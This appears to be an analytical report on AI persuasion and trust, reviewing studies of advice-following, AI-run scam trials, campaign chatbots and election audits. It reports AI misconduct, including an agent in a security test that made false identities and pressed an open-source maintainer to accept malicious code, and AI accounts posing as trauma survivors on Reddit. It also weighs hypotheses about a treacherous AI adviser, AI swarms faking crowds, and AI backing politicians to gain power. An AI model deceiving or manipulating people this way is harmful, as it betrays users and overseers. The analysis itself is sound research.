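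In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The protesters knew they were talking to a program, so an AI doesn't have to pose as a human for people to become attached to it. We can't tell from the protests how common such attachment is, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to write about it.

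Attachment to chatbots can also look more unusual than it is. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Unlike word games, however, some companion apps pressure users to stay. The same paper cites an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals, which kept people talking for longer.

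### Taking a machine's advice

Many people already rely on AI. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 British participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60 percent for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

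That is closer to high-stakes trust than anything in the experiments on closeness. However, people reported this themselves two weeks later, and a woman who was already planning to leave her job may count leaving it as following advice. People also seem to consider the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications.

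An experiment with real money shows how far ratings of trust can differ from behaviour. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person.

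| Adviser | Average planned donation | Advisers who affirmed the person's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | 87% |
| Another participant | £28.30 | 47% |
| Nobody | £30.40 | |

People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers. A randomly chosen person advised by ChatGPT would give their adviser a higher rating than a randomly chosen person advised by a human about 74 percent of the time. But the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance.

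This shows that people can call an adviser trustworthy without having let it change their minds. It doesn't show that trusted AI advisers can't change people's minds, because nobody had asked ChatGPT to raise or lower donations, and the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Some of ChatGPT's good ratings may have come from agreeing with people, since Maier and colleagues found that people thought advisers who agreed with them were less manipulative.

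### Pretending to be a person

An AI can avoid the disadvantages of being a machine by hiding that it is one. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

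An AI with a false identity can also invent a past. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments before the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People give trust to those who speak from hard experience, and an AI can invent a different experience for each argument.

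Criminals already earn deep trust through text. In a romance-baiting scam, someone poses online as a partner or friend for weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to people they have never met. So deep trust doesn't require meeting in person, although the victim has to believe that the other person physically exists. When a victim asks for a video call, scammers sometimes use a stand-in or a faked video.

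Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could do the trust-building part of a scam. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made small typing errors, waited before replying and stopped replying at night. Both partners followed plans based on real scams but kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic.

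The volunteers trusted the AI more on average. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 percent did so for the AI compared with 18 percent for the human. One volunteer had asked whether her partner was using AI, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

The sample is very small, with the percentages corresponding to about ten people and four. Depending on how many people installed both apps, chance alone would produce a gap this large between 3 and 18 percent of the time. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners had only six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so a professional swindler might have done better. Installing an app also takes much less trust than investing one's savings.

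Scammers seem to doubt that AI is ready for the last step, taking the victim's money. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. They described gangs that already used language models in the early stages but left the last step to their most skilled staff, who had to improvise and read the victim's emotions. This is evidence of what criminals believed between 2022 and 2025, and they may change their minds as models improve.

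Pretending to be human will probably also become less useful as people learn to expect it. In the lottery experiment, only 64 percent of the people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, although the researchers had promised not to deceive them. This suspicion protects people from machines but also makes it harder for them to trust honest strangers.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar on a real target during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, software that volunteers maintain in public. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve the code, but that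 person refused.

The Record reports that the institute had switched off the safety classifiers and allowed internet access, so ordinary users couldn't have run the same agent. It's also unclear whether the model understood it was dealing with real people, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

The refusal shows how vigilance can defeat a false identity. The maintainer could read the code without having to work out whether the people praising it existed. The new accounts also had no history of useful work, which is what usually earns trust in such projects. But one refusal is weak evidence of how often the trick would fail, and an agent that can try it on hundreds of projects needs only one careless maintainer to succeed.

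A patient attacker has won deep trust online. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression program found in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. He did, and in 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code that could let an intruder into computers that used the program. An engineer discovered it by luck within weeks. As far as anyone knows, Jia Tan was human, but the method required only text, technical skill and about two years.

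### Earning a record by being useful

An AI can use Jia Tan's method without a false name. If it gives a company good advice every day for a year, the company's staff will reasonably start to trust it, and they will check its work less often because checking takes time. This is probably the most important answer to the objection, because a reputation is just a record that people know about, and a machine can have one.

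What a good record proves depends on the danger. Suppose a careless adviser gives bad advice one time in ten. The chance that he gives 50 good answers in a row is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%,

so 50 good answers make carelessness very unlikely. But a treacherous adviser who is waiting for one big opportunity gives good answers until then, just as an honest one would. The record is therefore good evidence of ability and almost no evidence of loyalty. Romance-baiting scammers exploit this confusion when they let victims withdraw real money from the fake investment at first.

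With people, we fill this gap by asking what they would lose. An employee who betrays his firm may lose his career or go to prison. Nobody can punish an AI in quite the same way, but its developer can retrain it or shut it down, and a system that cared about its goals might want to avoid that. The company that sells the AI also has a lot to lose if the AI cheats customers. That gives users a reason to trust the company's intentions, but it doesn't protect them from faults the company hasn't noticed.

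An AI's track record also applies to a particular version of it. GPT-4o kept its name when new post-training made it more persuasive. Someone who had spent months learning how far to trust the older version had much less evidence about the newer one than she may have thought.

Some people expect politicians to come to depend on AI in this way. If a minister's AI assistant has been right about budgets and bills for a year and then tells her that a senior adviser is undermining her, she may believe it, even though the assistant isn't especially charming. Human advisers have always had the same opportunity, and democracies have survived them, partly because ministers hear from rival advisers and do much of the thinking themselves. That protection weakens if the AI also summarises the rivals' memos.

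### Borrowing someone else's standing

An AI can also influence people through a person or institution they already trust. When a doctor sends a patient advice that an AI drafted, the patient trusts the doctor, so the AI needs only the doctor's approval. The general's copy would gain authority in the same way if she signed its orders.

This can happen without any persuasive skill or intention to deceive. In 2025, West Midlands Police gave local officials a report that supported barring fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in Birmingham. Its evidence included an earlier match against West Ham that an AI assistant had made up. The officials had no reason to trust a chatbot's account of football hooliganism, but this one reached them through the police, whom they had reason to trust.

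An AI can affect high-stakes decisions most easily by borrowing the standing of someone who vouches for it, and this route also depends least on the AI's social skill. None of the experiments measures whether people would risk their savings or their jobs on the word of something they knew was an AI if no one else vouched for it. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closest. A stronger version would compare people who got the AI's advice with similar people who didn't, using bank or employment records instead of their own reports.

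## Can millions of conversations at once replace individual charisma?

An AI that never earns anyone's deep trust might still influence a country, because it can talk to far more people than a human persuader. An AI system can hold 10,000 conversations at once, as many as a canvasser may have in a career. People who think this scale could make up for having only ordinary charm usually add that an AI can tailor each conversation to the listener and pool what it learns from all of them.

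The Center on Long-Term Risk's early essay *Persuasion Tools* argues that many ways of persuading people work only after more refinement than any human has the time or data for, but that an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 6,300 people per opening line, so a million conversations would be enough to test about 160 lines.

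The evidence for tailoring is weaker, since personal information added little in the 2025 experiments. The UK AI Security Institute reports that post-training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. This training is a kind of pooling, because the model learns from other people's conversations. But the developer has to find out which conversations changed minds. Counting replies is quick and easy, but a message may get many replies because it annoys people.

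### Followers who recruit followers

Charisma doesn't depend on one person talking to everybody. A charismatic preacher wins over some people, who bring their friends and relatives, who bring others. Suppose he converts 100 people himself and each follower recruits r others on average. If r is below 1, the movement ends up with

100 / (1 − r)

members, which is 200 if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, it keeps growing until it runs out of people who are willing to join.

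If a chatbot privately persuades someone to favour a higher pension age, that person has no group to bring friends to, so r is probably close to zero. To match the preacher, whose r is 0.9, the AI would have to persuade all 1,000 people itself. If one conversation in ten succeeds, that takes 10,000 conversations, which is easy for a machine. But the preacher's followers see each other every week and keep each other loyal, while the effect of a single conversation fades.

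An AI could also work through people who already have charisma. Some people who worry about AI taking power think it would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans, because it could help many ambitious politicians at once and then focus on those who were succeeding. Lenin and Napoleon show that one person can take over a country. Sceptics reply that rivals notice and resist a newcomer, so such a rise requires a rare crisis. An AI could wait for a crisis, but even if it backed many politicians, the chance that any would succeed could still be low if each one's chance was very small. With 100 politicians who each have one chance in 1,000, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. The politicians would also have to accept the AI's help, though they might do so for its usefulness rather than its charm.

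### Faking the crowd

A third possibility is to fake the followers. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal in different voices and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Schroeder and colleagues expect such swarms to make it look as if many unconnected people agree.

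Holding many conversations at once could persuade even a sensible reader. Suppose a woman thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and each neighbour who independently confirms it should multiply the odds by 1.5. After ten neighbours, she should give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, that it is true. If the ten neighbours are really accounts run by one program, together they should count as at most one neighbour, and the odds should be no higher than 1.5 to 1. She can judge each account carefully and still be badly wrong if she assumes they are independent.

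The paper is mostly a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. Earlier propaganda campaigns have a poor record. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some limits of that operation, which relied on human staff. They seem right about cost and speed, but cheaper posts don't automatically reach the other 99 percent of users. Accounts that join local groups and behave normally for months have a better chance of reaching them.

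Malicious AI swarms would also be harder to catch, because platforms look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and AI can vary each account's slang, pictures and posting times. Honest groups could run swarms too, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that these would cancel out the malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest groups can't pretend to be other people.

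### How much a small share can do

Three numbers determine how far a campaign of conversations moves a whole population on average:

average shift = share reached × effect × share that lasts.

If 1 percent of a population talks to an AI for ten minutes and 40 percent of a 10-percentage-point effect lasts, the average lasting shift across the whole population is 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 percentage points.

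A shift that small matters only in a very close contest. In an electorate where most voters are firmly on one side, a lasting 4-point shift might move about 0.7 percent of the people it reaches from one candidate to the other. About 6 million people voted in Florida in the 2000 presidential election. Reaching 1 percent of them would have switched about 400 votes and changed the margin by about 800, more than the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won the state.

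Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some are easier to increase than others. If the trend from the 2025 experiments holds, doubling the effect just by using larger models would take millions of times as much computation. The share of people reached could in principle rise from 1 percent to 50 percent. So an AI's influence on a population may depend much more on how many people it reaches than on how intelligent it is.

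### The price of a listener

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of winning one supporter (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). In their first experiment, some Americans talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. Both raised the share of people who supported it by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

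The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot. Dividing the price of a conversation by the lasting 5-point effect gives the cost of each supporter:

| How they found listeners | Cost per conversation | Cost per supporter won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

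Each conversation cost $3.68, and nearly all of that went on getting people to talk. Running the model cost only about 5 cents, so a free model would have lowered the total by about 1 percent.

Chen and colleagues estimate that winning a supporter with YouTube adverts costs $100, but their comparison with chatbots is fragile. They assumed that adverts are only 1 percent as effective in real life as in their experiment, while chatbots are just as effective in both. The 1 percent was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess, 14 percent, would cut the cost to about $7 and make adverts much cheaper than chatbots.

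Their estimates of scale depend less on that assumption. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering payment, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. If the chatbot talked to every American user of Prolific, it would win about 5,500.

Campaigns got similar rates when they tried AI text messages before the November 2026 midterm elections. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7 percent. Vector Political, which trains chatbots for campaigns, sent over 3 million texts and got over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 percent. It says 10 to 20 percent of the people who replied stayed for at least an hour, far longer than in the experiments.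 That figure comes from the company selling the service, and a long conversation doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

More texting could make voters' attention even scarcer. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with technology, says political texts worked until campaigns overused them. One woman in Cleveland was getting up to five a day. AI lets a campaign send a million texts as easily as a thousand, but every other campaign can do the same, and voters have no more time to read them.

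### Assistants that people already consult

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15 percent of the world's population. The company doesn't have to buy their attention. If a conversation costs 5 cents and wins a lasting supporter one time in twenty, as Chen and colleagues assumed, each supporter costs about $1.

Between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the survey, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. If AI shifts these users by 10 percentage points and 40 percent of that shift lasts, the average shift across all adults would be 0.3 points at the lower figure and 1.6 at the higher one. This assumes that every assistant argues for the same side as hard as the models in the experiments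 did.

Nothing like that seems to have happened in 2026. In the last days before the vote, the Princeton team had 160 people in five states ask the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts. When ChatGPT could use what it remembered about them, its answers shifted towards their own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. This shift may harden people's opinions, but it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so much of it cancels out overall. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

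Longer conversations may produce more recommendations. *دراسة أميركية*, an article about a Yale study in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, reports that 36 percent of about 2,500 regular chatbot users asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. After users had explained their views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent. The Princeton questions mentioned only one priority, such as the cost of living, which may explain why they drew fewer recommendations. A recommendation can help a voter find the candidate who agrees with her, but the assistant decides which of her views to ask about and how to weigh them, and she may not notice if it does this unfairly.

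The repeat audit in CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) found that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed within about two weeks. It now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the recommendations favoured Democrats. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong. So an update or an error could lead an assistant to influence many people unintentionally.

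Outsiders can affect the answers too. According to 聯合新聞網's *美期中選舉前 AI引用數十個偽造競選網站* (2026), a Taiwanese report on American research, a group called Caucus AI built 52 websites, at $12 each, about real Senate candidates. Within 19 hours, AI systems were using them in their answers. The experiment showed how cheaply someone could reach people who already trust their AI assistant. It didn't show that AI systems would repeat lies, because the sites gave the candidates' real positions and carried disclaimers.

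Scale also makes this kind of influence easier to catch. The Princeton team needed only 160 volunteers to detect a lean of a tenth of a standard deviation, so a company that secretly favoured one party would risk discovery. An audit with fixed questions could still miss a bias that appeared only in other conversations, such as those with undecided voters.

### Looking for the effect in real life

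Tadepalli argues that if AI is so persuasive, its effects should be visible by now. He points out that people in experiments volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly, while a real canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door. Simon expects scarce attention to limit good uses of AI persuasion as well as bad ones.

Tadepalli's main example is the midterms. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-made adverts, over 90 percent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If Republican AI messages had caused a late swing, Tadepalli would have expected the polls to underestimate Republicans instead.

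This is weak evidence about AI conversation. The adverts were mostly cheap films, such as one of Democrats plotting inside a Trojan horse, and a film can't answer a viewer's objections. The Republicans might also have lost by more without them. As for conversations, there were too few to affect the polls. Suppose 100 million people voted and Vector Political's 35,000 conversations all worked as well as those in the laboratory. The average shift would be

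0.00035 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.0014 percentage points.

No poll could detect that, so the results would have looked the same whether the chatbots were very persuasive or had no effect. A campaign could measure their effect by randomly assigning the voters who reply to either a persuasive chatbot or an unrelated conversation, then surveying both groups.

Tadepalli could fairly ask why campaigns held so few conversations if the method works. One reason is that the technology is new to them. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that researchers identified less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made adverts in the 2024 cycle. Convos, another texting firm, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026. Some firms also say their clients don't want voters to know they use the technology.

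Foreign propaganda is a better example for Tadepalli, because propagandists don't care about public opinion of AI. In OpenAI's first report on the subject, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and many operations have used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. But those operations used older models, and OpenAI can report only the ones it catches. A successful operation might stay hidden, which weakens the argument from silence but isn't evidence that such operations exist.

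Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the laboratory results, but he is less confident that AI's real ability is low. He notes that published studies lag behind the newest models and that ethics rules stop researchers from testing everything a dishonest persuader would try. The AI accounts in the secret Reddit experiment lied freely and changed more minds than about 98 percent of users did. People went to that forum to have their views challenged, which made them easier to persuade, but the experiment is at least one case of real-life AI persuasion that readers failed to notice.

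In field studies so far, few people have chosen to talk to a political chatbot. An assistant with a billion users could avoid that problem, and the studies don't show that the conversations fail when people do have them.

### When rivals use the same tools

Competition could cancel much of the effect. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, policy conversations with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her, as CBS News reports, and a chatbot supporting Trump moved her supporters 2.3 points towards him. If each side had reached the same number of the other's supporters, the average shift among everyone reached would have been

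(4 − 2.3) / 2 ≈ 0.9 points

towards Harris. Better models on both sides could leave this difference unchanged.

This protection works only if people hear from both sides. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could influence someone's friends, colleagues and news as well as talking to the person directly. It adds that even if two AIs debated each other openly, the better case might not win, and nobody may have asked the second AI to expose the first one's lies.

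In sales conversations, there is often nobody arguing the other side, just as nobody argued against giving in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Companies could easily measure how much money these conversations bring in, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Fraudsters also don't need to persuade many people. Suppose a gang got conversations at the same rate as Vector Political, about 35,000 from 3 million texts, and one in a hundred of those people then sent $1,000. The gang would collect $350,000 from 350 victims. If a candidate won 350 votes from the same number of conversations, they would make almost no difference in most elections.
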